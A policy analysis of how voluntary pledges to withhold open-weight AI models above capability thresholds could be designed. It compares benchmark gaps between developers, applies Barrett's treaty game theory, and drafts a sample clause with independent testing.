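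The estimated gap of 4 to 7 months is narrower than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI cautions that the seven-month figure rests on weaker evidence, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably understates their abilities. It adds that the estimate does not cover biology or any other field, and does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

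Later tests suggest that open models had not repeated them by the autumn. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

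### Five developers on one index

A lag for "open models" describes only the best of them, and most open developers are further behind. The table shows scores from early November 2026 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It also shows how many hosting offers Artificial Analysis lists for each open model, sometimes several from one company, and a blended price per million tokens (fragments of text) read or written.

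| Developer | Model | Score | Hosting offers | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (closed) | Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59 | – | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 18 | $1.54 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 33 | 26 | $0.18 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 29 | $0.90 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 4 | $0.18 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 1 | $0.40 |

The frontier score is the least certain number here. Artificial Analysis announced on 28 October that Gemini 4 Carbon led version 5 of the index, but the score of about 59 comes from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes the index without stating the version. An error in the score would change the open models' distances from the frontier but not their order.

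Moonshot is far ahead of the other four, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi are too close together for their order to mean much. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses a different scale, the Progress Index, and ranks Tencent's Hy4 second, ahead of DeepSeek.

These scores aren't comparable with older ones because Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, has since replaced many of the tests. In July, on version 4.1, Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3's successor is about 13 points behind the leader in the table. Moonshot may have lost ground, but Raschka (2026), who copies the scores into a public gallery of model designs, warns that differences between versions may reflect the tests as much as the models.

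This matters for any pledge that states a distance in index points. A promise to publish nothing within 10 points of the leader would have covered both K3 and GLM-5.2 in July, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leader scored 60. In November it would have covered no open-weight developer.

### General ability and dangerous ability

No general index measures danger. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its index, which cover office documents, business software, programming, research physics, scientific computing, factual recall and hard exam questions. One programming test includes some security tasks, but none of the nine measures whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen or break into a network.

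A model's general ability can differ widely from its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on general ability but was far behind on attacking Chrome. GLM-5.3 scores only 32 on the general index but did well at attacking Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Under a rule based on general scores, GLM-5.3 would fall well below the threshold and its release would be unrestricted.

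General scores still help predict who will soon reach a dangerous level, since stronger models tend to be better at most things, but they can't replace direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Whom each threshold would bind

The next table applies three possible pledges to the November scores. Under the first, developers would publish no model that scores within 15 points of the frontier (44 or above). Under the second, they would publish no model as strong as the best open-weight model, which scores 46. Under the third, they would publish no model that exceeds a fixed danger level in tests of cyberattack or biology.

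| Developer | 15 points below the frontier | Strongest open-weight model | Fixed danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Binds it already, by 2 points | Binds its next model if that is no weaker | Probably binds it early |
| DeepSeek | Leaves 11 points of room | Leaves 13 points | Unclear; weaker than Z.ai at cyberattack in July |
| Z.ai | Leaves 12 points | Leaves 14 points | Probably binds it early |
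| Xiaomi | Leaves 14 points | Leaves 16 points | Unknown |
| Mistral | Leaves 18 points | Leaves 20 points | Unknown, probably later |

The first column depends almost entirely on the size of the distance. At 10 points the pledge would bind no open developer, and at 30 it would bind all of them except Mistral, though Xiaomi would be included by only one point. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest models but already keep the weights of those models private, so only Moonshot would change its behaviour under this pledge.

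DeepSeek already uses the strongest open-weight model as a threshold, but it reviews models above that threshold instead of withholding them. If releases above the threshold were banned, Moonshot could not publish any improvement on its own work, while four competitors could keep publishing for some time.

The last column depends on mostly unpublished tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyberattack when it came out, though still significantly below the strongest closed American models. Its successor led Epoch's cyber index in October. That makes Z.ai as likely as Moonshot to reach a cyber limit first, despite the 14-point gap between them on general ability. K3.1 Pro may have come out too late for Epoch's comparison. The public evidence doesn't support any ranking of the five on biology.

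Mistral would lose nothing now under the two pledges that rank models, and probably nothing yet under the one with a fixed threshold. It might not have to do much extra testing either, because the European Union requires similar tests of any model it treats as posing systemic risk.

### What developers earn by giving weights away

Developers who publish their weights give away the thing that cost most to make, so they need other sources of income, such as hosting. Most users pay someone to run a large model instead of downloading it. The developer can sell this service, but so can anyone else who has the weights. The 18 hosting offers for Kimi K3.1 Pro include one from Moonshot itself and one from Databricks, an American data company. Moonshot tries to compete on speed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists a faster version of K3.1 Pro that finishes an average test task in 16 minutes instead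 of 39, with the same score.

Mistral is the only company in the list that hosts Mistral Large 4, so it keeps all the hosting income from that model. This could be because of restrictive licence terms or a lack of demand. Either way, open release has spread the model less widely than it could have, so Mistral would lose less distribution by withholding the weights.

Wide adoption of an open-weight model benefits its developer indirectly. DeepSeek received no reported fee when Rakuten built its Japanese model on one of DeepSeek's, but Rakuten's engineers presumably learned DeepSeek's tools. Such adoption may not last if a developer keeps publishing models weaker than its rivals', because users choose models by price and capability.

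Services matter more for Mistral. A bank or ministry that wants a model on its own machines also needs somebody to install, adapt and fix it, and the company that trained the model is well placed to do so. Such customers choose a supplier partly for its location. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, announced that it would invest €1.3 billion in Mistral and work with the company on using AI in ASML's products. Mistral's models also do best at the work such customers pay for. In Raschka's breakdown, Mistral Large 4 scores about 41 for office work, 19 for coding and 13 for science.

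Other developers publish weights to help sell something else. Nvidia releases open models and sells the chips that run them, while Alibaba sells cloud computing and Xiaomi sells phones and cars. Some publish mainly for national standing. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, lists K2 Horizon at a price of zero. Governments in China and the United States also treat strong open models as a source of influence abroad, so their developers can receive public money, computing power and political protection.

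A restriction therefore costs a lab the difference between what it would earn by publishing a model and what it would earn by only selling access to it, and that difference varies. Moonshot might even earn more from a closed K3.1 Pro, because it would take over the other hosts' business and few customers could run such a large model themselves. Its marketing team reportedly hoped that closed models would earn more.

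But many of the customers who now use K3.1 Pro through Databricks might not send their data to a company in China. A closed Kimi would also compete directly with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores about 13 points higher, and customers could no longer control the model themselves. Openness is therefore probably valuable to Moonshot, though no public figures show how valuable. A company like Xiaomi, which earns its money from devices, would lose less.

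### Who gains when a stronger model stays private

A restriction hurts the strongest open developer the most because it has the most users to lose. Some of those users need the weights for secrecy or customisation, so they can't switch to a closed model and instead move to the best remaining open one.

If Moonshot had kept both K3 and K3.1 Pro private, DeepSeek would lead the November ranking at 33, followed by Z.ai at 32, the American start-up Thinking Machines at 31 and Xiaomi at 30. Mistral would be 7 points behind the best open model instead of 20. Its own score would be the same, but a European customer who now has to choose between a much stronger Chinese model and a local one would find it much easier to choose the local one.

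A lab behind the leaders has a commercial reason to support a limit just above its own models. Mistral or Xiaomi could face the suspicion that David Sacks raised about Anthropic if either campaigned for a pledge that bound only Moonshot. That wouldn't make the pledge wrong, but Moonshot would have a good reason to ask for a threshold based on how dangerous a model is instead of how it ranks.

### Barrett on minimum participation

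Even a danger test would leave Moonshot with the free-rider problem, which the economist Scott Barrett has analysed for environmental treaties. No court can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better inside than outside, given what the others do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett showed with a mathematical model that when many countries share a problem and cooperation would help a lot, such treaties tend to attract few members. They attract many mainly when they demand little that the members wouldn't have done anyway.

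*Environment and Statecraft* (2003) discusses at length one remedy, a minimum participation clause. The treaty takes effect only when enough countries have joined, so no country has to restrain itself alone, and each knows that its refusal may block the agreement.

Here is an example for model weights, with invented numbers. Three developers can each publish a model past the danger level. Users who want such a model are worth 6 units in total, split equally among the developers that publish. If anyone publishes, attackers get the model, and each of the three developers loses 5 units through attacks on its own business, lost trust and government crackdowns. The loss is the same whether one developer publishes or all three do.

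| Developers that publish | Result for each publisher | Result for each that withholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 6 − 5 = 1 | −5 |
| Two | 3 − 5 = −2 | −5 |
| Three | 2 − 5 = −3 | – |

Each developer does better by publishing, whatever the others do. If nobody else publishes, it gets 1 instead of 0. If one other developer does, it gets −2 instead of −5, and if both others do, it gets −3 instead of −5. So all three publish and each gets −3, although they would all prefer the 0 they would get if none of them published.

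Now suppose they write a pledge that takes effect only if all three sign. A developer that refuses ends the others' restraint and gets −3, while one that signs gets 0, so all three have a reason to sign. A pledge that takes effect with two signatures fails because the third developer would stay out, publish alone and get 1, while the two signatories got −5 each. Either signatory would then do better to leave, ending the pledge and returning everyone to −3. A climate treaty can achieve something with most of the large polluters, but in this example the pledge needs every developer that could publish.

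Once the pledge is in force, a developer that signed it can still earn 1 instead of 0 by breaking it, at least until the others respond by publishing too. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handled a similar temptation by restricting trade in them with countries outside the treaty, and Barrett credits that threat with much of the treaty's success. Hosting companies could play a comparable role by refusing to carry models published in breach of the pledge. If their refusal cut a lone publisher's income from 6 to 4, publishing would bring −1, and the developer would do better to keep the pledge. Hosts can't stop downloads, so their refusal would weaken only the commercial motive for publishing.

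Mistral has no model past the danger level, so it can sign the pledge without withholding anything, and it would gain users whenever the others withhold. If the clause required only three names, two of the strong developers and Mistral could bring the pledge into force while the remaining strong developer published. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by requiring at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A release pledge would have to count only developers that can publish a model above the threshold, and would need a way to add new ones as they catch up.

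The example also assumes that a dangerous release harms the developers themselves. If each lost only 1 when a dangerous model came out, instead of 5, all three would publish and end at 2 − 1 = 1, which is better for them than restraint. No participation clause could help, because they would have no common interest in withholding. Their losses might be this small if the victims of an attack were on another continent and unable to recover anything from the developer. Developers would then need some other reason to sign, such as liability or pressure from their own government.

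### A pledge that only laggards sign

If Mistral, Xiaomi and a few others signed a pledge tied to the strongest open-weight model, it would not keep any model private, and Moonshot and Z.ai could carry on as before. The signatories might still be praised as responsible, and governments might use the pledge as a reason to postpone rules that bind the leading labs.

Such a pledge could achieve something if it also imposed duties below the threshold. Few developers follow the testing practices that Paskov and colleagues looked for, so a promise to adopt them would change what most developers do. Early signatories could also agree on the danger tests, then promise to withhold model weights only once named leading developers had signed. They would risk nothing by waiting, and Moonshot would know exactly which competitors its signature would bind.

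A lab that is behind but expects to catch up faces a harder choice. Suppose the leaders sign, and their restraint brings the lab users worth 2 units if it stays below the threshold for the life of the pledge. If it crosses the threshold in that time, it gets none of this gain and loses 3 units by withholding its own model. With a 30% chance of crossing, its expected result is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so it should sign. At 40% it breaks even, and at 60% it expects to lose 1. If the leaders don't sign, the gain disappears, and even a lab with a 30% chance of crossing expects to lose 0.9 by signing. These calculations leave out any benefit from avoiding attacks, which would make signing more attractive.

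A developer's chance of crossing a threshold depends on the type of threshold. If a pledge is tied to the strongest open-weight model, a developer crosses the threshold only by overtaking all its open rivals. That is unlikely for Mistral, which is 20 points behind, but a real possibility for the leading Chinese labs. On tests by CAISI, AISI and Epoch, the best open model at cyberattack came from Z.ai in June 2026, Moonshot in July and Z.ai again by October. Both companies should expect such a rule to apply to them before long.

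A developer behind the frontier can cross a fixed danger level just by continuing to improve, without overtaking anyone. While open models as a group stay a few months behind the frontier, even a slow developer can expect to reach today's frontier level eventually. Mistral would therefore have more reason to hesitate over a fixed danger level than over either ranking rule, even though only the fixed level would limit what attackers can download once the leaders have moved on to stronger models. Mistral might still accept a short, renewable pledge, which would let it reassess its chance of crossing the level before committing further.

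## How thresholds drift and how a pledge could hold them

A lab like Mistral can estimate its chance of crossing a threshold only if it knows whether the threshold will change, and most of the real ones will. The table lists what can change which models or machines each rule covers, even though nobody has decided that any of them has become safer or more dangerous.

| Rule | What moves it | Who can cause the change |
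|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's tiers | A stronger open-weight or closed model comes out | Any developer |
| China's draft export list | Other models push one out of the global top ten; the compute and size tests stay put | Competitors, and whoever ranks the models |
| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | Rivals' open models raise the baseline for added risk | Open-weight developers |
| Meta's framework | Meta rewrites the definitions, or its control groups get better AI tools | Mostly Meta |
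| EU AI Act | Training methods improve; laggards can argue that the frontier has left them behind | Researchers and leading developers |
| American computer controls, 1991–2002 | Chips get faster and cheaper, and officials raise the limit | Manufacturers and officials |
| American rule on weights, 2025 | A stronger open-weight model comes out | Any developer that publishes |

Most of these changes loosen the rule. The EU's threshold drifts both ways, because larger training runs put more models above it each year while better methods let equally capable models stay below it. Meta is the only rule-maker in the table that mostly controls how its own threshold moves, and it has changed its definitions more than once.

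### How long an exemption lasts

The frontier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from about 6 a year before that. The calculations below only illustrate how quickly the movement matters, because the index measures general ability and the pledges are invented.

Suppose that in August 2025 some developers had promised not to publish any model scoring 150 or more. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out that month, scored 150 and was then the best model on the index. A developer whose models score *c* and improve by *g* points a year stays below a fixed threshold *T* for (*T* − *c*)/*g* years.

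A developer four months behind the frontier would have been at about 145.3, 4.7 points short of the threshold of 150. If it improved as fast as the frontier, at 14 points a year, it would have reached 150 four months later, in December 2025. A developer twelve months behind would have started at 136 and reached 150 in August 2026.

When the threshold sits at the current frontier, the exemption lasts as long as the developer's lag. A higher threshold extends the exemption by the same amount for every developer. Raising the threshold by seven points would have added six months, so the two developers would have stayed exempt for ten and eighteen months.

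Real progress is less steady than this. The best open-weight model in August 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 144.8. At the frontier's pace, open models would have reached 150 before the end of the year, but they took about eight months. They gained roughly 6 points in the nine months to April 2026 and another 6 in the next three months, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 at 157.3. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

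Mistral's case is even less certain. Its Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026. Mistral would cross 150 in about six months at the frontier's pace, but it would take about a year at its own pace over the previous year, when it gained about 7 points. The data don't include Mistral Large 4. A lab deciding whether to sign would need to estimate how fast it is improving, and it probably knows more about that than the other signatories do.

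The table compares the highest scores that the fixed threshold and two relative ones would allow, assuming that somebody outside the pledge always publishes a model four months behind the frontier. Under the first relative threshold, a developer may publish any model at least 14 points (a year's progress) behind the best model in the world. Under the second, it may publish any model weaker than the strongest open-weight model.

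| Date | Frontier | Fixed threshold | A year behind the frontier | Strongest open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150 | 150 | 136 | 145 |
| December 2025 | 155 | 150 | 141 | 150 |
| August 2026 | 164 | 150 | 150 | 159 |
| August 2027 | 178 | 150 | 164 | 173 |

In mid-August 2026 the top score on the index was 162.5 and the best open-weight model, K3, scored 157.3, so the straight-line estimates in the third row were a little too high for both. The last row extends a trend that Epoch fitted only to June 2026, and every figure in it except the fixed one would change if the frontier advanced faster or slower.

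### What each kind of threshold gives up

The fixed threshold marks the same level of capability over time, so a model at GPT-5's level is above it in both 2025 and 2027. But the developer a year behind loses its exemption in August 2026, and a year later its newest model is 14 points over the threshold. The laggards signed because the pledge restricted them little at first, but by then every developer that has kept improving must either stop releasing its best models as open weights or leave the pledge.

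A rule set a year behind the frontier has the opposite effect. A developer that stays twelve months behind can publish everything it builds, while one that stays four months behind can never publish its current best model. But the limit rises with the frontier. It reaches GPT-5's level in August 2026 and would reach the level of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in Epoch's September data, in June 2027. A signatory could then publish a model that it would have had to keep private a year earlier.

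In the table, the threshold tied to the strongest open-weight model rises at the same pace but stays about nine points higher, because it follows an outsider only four months behind the frontier. If every capable developer signed a promise not to match or beat the open record, this threshold would stay where it was on the day they signed. It rises only if an outsider releases a model above it, or a signatory does so with permission, such as DeepSeek's committee can give.

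A serious argument for letting the threshold rise is that the world is better prepared for a model released a year after the frontier reached its level. By then, defenders have had twelve months with equally strong closed models and have stronger ones too. Similarly, a cryptographer who finds a flaw in a widely used scheme tells the people who can fix it, gives them perhaps 90 days, and then publishes.

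That works because a fix usually exists and the deadline is long enough to install it. A year may be enough time for a software flaw but far too short for a vaccine. The deadline also passes even if nobody has used the time, and by then the developer has a finished model and waiting customers. So a delay is reasonable for dangers that defenders can remove before it ends. For other dangers, only a fixed threshold keeps the ability away from attackers, and only while the developers able to publish it keep the pledge.

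Neither kind covers every case. A published model may be harmless on its own in 2026 but harmful in 2027, when someone can pair it with a stronger closed model that plans the work and delegates the steps it refuses to do.

### How the limit slips

Thresholds rise fastest when a developer outside the pledge releases a stronger open model. When Moonshot published K3, the record score for open models rose from 152.0, set by Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to 157.3, a gain equal to about four and a half months of frontier progress. Under a rule tied to that record, every signatory would have been allowed to release models scoring 5.3 points higher from that day.

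Small steps can move the threshold just as far. Between July 2025 and the release of K3, every new open-weight record on the index beat the previous one by less than 3 points, and Epoch's 90% error range for a single model is typically around 3 points wide. Each developer could fairly have said that its model was not clearly stronger than one already available to download. Including K3, the record rose 12.5 points in a year, about eleven months of progress at the frontier.

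DeepSeek tries to deal with this in its policy. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that for each harm the company records severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution is better than ignoring it, and few other developers promise to do so. But as reported, the policy sets no cumulative total at which releases must stop.

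Weak testing loosens a limit even if nobody rewrites it, for instance when a developer tests its own model less thoroughly than a rival's. 程 lists three open problems for the whole industry: how to keep testing models without their guardrails, how to quantify the safety margin, and how to act quickly enough on signs of danger after a release. Until somebody can measure the margin, what counts as "sufficient margin" will depend on a committee's judgment, which can change from week to week.

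A model's score can change too, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as it adds models and benchmarks, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in the edition that Epoch AI used in May 2026 and 150.9 in the September edition, so a limit of 150 would have allowed its release in May and barred it in September. Meta's Muse Spark moved the other way, from 155.1 to 152.6, a drop equal to about two months of frontier progress.

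*How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to cross a given score has usually had some luck, because several models are close to the line and the one with the most favourable error crosses first. The same bias should affect any rule that uses "the strongest open-weight model" as its reference. The highest of several uncertain scores is probably an overestimate, so the limit is somewhat too high from the start.

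Thresholds also drift when companies redefine them under commercial pressure. This rarely looks like a retreat, because a new version of a policy usually fixes real faults while relaxing something else, as Meta's April 2026 rewrite did. 程 describes DeepSeek's framework as designed to evolve, which is sensible for a new field but also lets the company change it whenever a release is at stake.

Developers do not always give in to pressure. Yicai reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to finish its safeguards. That is a delay of about two months, though, while a developer that keeps a finished open-weight model private gives up releasing it for as long as the pledge lasts.

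### Remedies and their costs

The most important remedy is to define the threshold by a specific dangerous capability instead of a rank or a general score. For example, signatories might pledge not to publish any model that can carry out a particular simulated network attack from start to finish without human help. Whether a model can do this doesn't depend on what rivals have released.

The baseline also has to stay fixed, so a pledge that limits added help for novices should measure it against web search alone, or against the general tools of a stated year. But tests of particular dangers are slow and expensive, and they miss dangers that nobody listed. Publishing the tests in detail could also help attackers and let developers train their models to fail them. Because the threshold is fixed, lagging developers will eventually reach it.

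A pledge that keeps some relative element can exclude outsiders' releases from the reference. If only models that had passed the signatories' own tests counted, K3 would not have raised anybody's limit. This rule is easy to write and closes the fastest route to threshold drift. But it leaves signatories unable to publish models weaker than one their customers can already download. Withholding each of those models brings a small safety gain and a large commercial loss, and a developer in that position will think about leaving the pledge. Excluding outsiders also doesn't stop signatories from raising one another's limits in small steps.

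A fixed delay after the frontier may not give developers a firm date to plan around. On Epoch's trend line, the frontier reached K3's score in February 2026, so a one-year delay would have held K3 back until February 2027. But Epoch's error range for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the frontier passed those scores in early December 2025 and mid-April 2026, so the permitted date could fall anywhere in a window of more than four months. Counting instead from the first closed model that outscored K3, GPT-5.4 Pro, gives March 2027.

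Anyone measuring the delay must also choose which ability to time, because open models trail by more on cyberattack than on Epoch's general index. Epoch AI even finds a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

A delay measured in months lets open models catch up if the leading labs pause. If the closed labs stop at 164 for a year, a twelve-month delay lets open developers publish at 150 when the pause begins and at 164 when it ends, so the gap meant to protect people closes. A rule that sets the gap in points keeps the limit at 150 until the frontier moves again. The points rule is safer in this case, but it means that a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI would freeze Moonshot's releases, which Moonshot is unlikely to accept.

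Developers can make a threshold harder to weaken by pledging to loosen it only at set reviews and only by a supermajority. A two-thirds rule stops one impatient company, but if six developers hold all the votes, four of them can still loosen the limit, and after a surprise release all six may want to. If the six instead sit on a council of nine with three members from public testing institutes, and loosening takes seven votes, the developers can't do it alone. Tightening can take a simple majority, at any time, because a mistaken delay does less lasting harm than a mistaken release.

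The drawback is rigidity, because a bad test could stay in force until the next review. A body of rivals that votes on one another's releases would also raise antitrust concerns. Keeping a few older models as anchors could reduce the rigidity. Epoch does this with its scale, which it pins to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Testers could replace a danger test that is no longer useful at any time, provided the new test put every anchor on the same side of the limit as the old one had.

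Independent testers deal with weak testing most directly. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that without common standards outsiders can't verify whether a company's safety framework works or whether the company follows it. Having the same testers put the same effort into every signatory's model would remove much of this difference between companies.

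Outside testers need the model before release, with time to work on it. DeepSeek promises that every release will come with a model card that summarises its test results, including outside ones, and explains why it is publishing the model. This makes releases more open, but readers get the card at the same time as the weights. Testing beforehand takes weeks and money, and companies must trust outsiders with their most valuable files. Very few teams are competent to do it. If the developer picks and pays the testers, they also have a reason to please it, so a pledge should require that testers be paid from a common fund.

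A pledge can avoid testing every model by using training compute to choose which models to test and capability tests to decide which to restrict. The usual compute screen is too coarse for open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about eleven times as much, and GPT-5 scored two points higher. A screen at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have exempted K2.5 from testing.

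Small models can be strong as well. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, scored 145 in April 2026, higher than the best model at the end of 2024. A second trigger, based on a general score that is easy to measure, would catch such models. It can't be set very low, since every 2026 model in Epoch's September data scores above 140 and a trigger at that level would catch all of them. At any level, the trigger will catch more models each year, which is tolerable because a model that crosses it is only sent for testing.

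### When an outsider publishes above the threshold

No remedy prevents a developer outside the pledge from publishing a model that the signatories would have kept private. The pledge needs to state in advance how the signatories will respond, because they will be under the greatest pressure to improvise in the weeks after such a release.

They could treat the pledge as over. This would accurately reflect marginal risk, and the threat of collapse may persuade a reluctant developer to join, as in Barrett's account of treaties that need a minimum number of members. But it would also let one company end everyone's restraint in every risk area by releasing a model that may be dangerous in only one area.

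The pledge could also stay unchanged after a company releases a model above the threshold. A signatory would then withhold a model whose dangerous skill anyone can get elsewhere, and it would gradually lose users to that company. If it leaves the pledge for that reason, its later models will go untested too.

A middle course would be to test the outsider's model first and then match it only in areas where it crosses a limit. The testers can download the model and run the same tests on it. They should often find that it is strong in general but still below the danger limits. K3 came close to the leaders on general ability but trailed far behind them at attacking Chrome. If the model is below the limits, nothing needs to change. If it crosses one, the signatories could get permission to publish models that are no more dangerous than it in that area, after a delay in which companies patch their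 systems. All the limits, including the one crossed, would stay where they were.

Permission should depend on a model's cost as well as its skill, since a cheaper model gives attackers more attempts for the same money. It seems wise to offer no such permission for biology. The tests have wide margins of error, which makes it hard to establish that a model is "no more dangerous", and a mistake with a pathogen would do far more harm than one with a network.

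### A sample clause

The following clause combines the remedies that hold up best. It leaves out any reference to rank. It also leaves out the fixed delay after the frontier, because the date is so hard to determine. The numbers are placeholders.

> 1. If a model's training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or if the model scores 145 or more on the September 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a signatory will give it to two testers, paid from a common fund, before publishing its weights.
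>
> 2. The testers will train away the model's refusals, give it the best tools they have, and run the agreed biology and network tests.
>
> 3. The signatory will not publish the weights if either tester finds that (a) people without laboratory training complete the agreed harmless stand-in tasks at least 10 percentage points more often with the model than with web search alone, or (b) the model completes the agreed network attack without human help in any of 100 attempts. These limits do not depend on what other models can do.
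>
> 4. A council of nine, six members chosen by the signatories and three by public testing institutes, will review the limits every January. It may loosen a limit only at a January review, by seven votes, but may tighten one at any time, by five votes.
>
> 5. When a developer outside the pledge publishes a model that meets either condition in paragraph 1, the testers will test it within 30 days. If it crosses limit (b), the council may by seven votes allow signatories, from 90 days after the finding, to publish models that the testers find no more capable of such attacks than that model and no cheaper to use for them. This permission ends at the next January review unless seven members renew it. The council may not grant it for limit (a).
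>
> 6. A signatory may leave after six months' notice and will keep to the limits until it leaves.

Suppose this clause is in force and, on 1 March 2027, a start-up nobody had been watching publishes a model 8 points above the previous open record. The surprise has to come from a newcomer because the pledge would not have started without the known strong developers. One signatory has a slightly weaker unpublished model that the testers have already failed because it completed the network attack twice in 100 attempts.

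Under a rule tied to the strongest open-weight model, the signatory could upload its model that afternoon. Under the clause, the testers first have until 31 March to examine the start-up's model. If that model fails to complete the attack, the signatory's model stays private, whatever the general scores are. If it succeeds, the council can vote, and the earliest release date is 29 June.

The signatory has therefore lost about four months, in which the frontier would rise by nearly 5 points at its recent pace and some customers would move to the start-up. That is a substantial loss. But if the signatory gave notice on the day of the surprise, it couldn't publish until 1 September, so waiting for the council is quicker as long as it expects to win the vote. The six-month notice period exists mainly to make waiting quicker than giving notice. Only reputation and the cooperation of hosting companies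 would enforce it, unless a government wrote it into law.

The clause works less well against a newcomer that keeps publishing more dangerous models. If the start-up released one every four months, the council could let the signatories follow about four months behind, and the network limit would in practice drift. The drift would be slower than under DeepSeek's tiers, and each step would need seven recorded votes, one of them from outside the industry. The signatories could also use each delay to warn the companies at risk, but none of this would stop the start-up.

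The clause would affect a laggard much less. A developer whose model scores 142 and took less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train needs no test, and one just past the screen loses only time. A laggard can keep publishing until one of its models can do one of the two things on the list. That may be years away, or it may happen with the next release, since general scores predict these skills only loosely.
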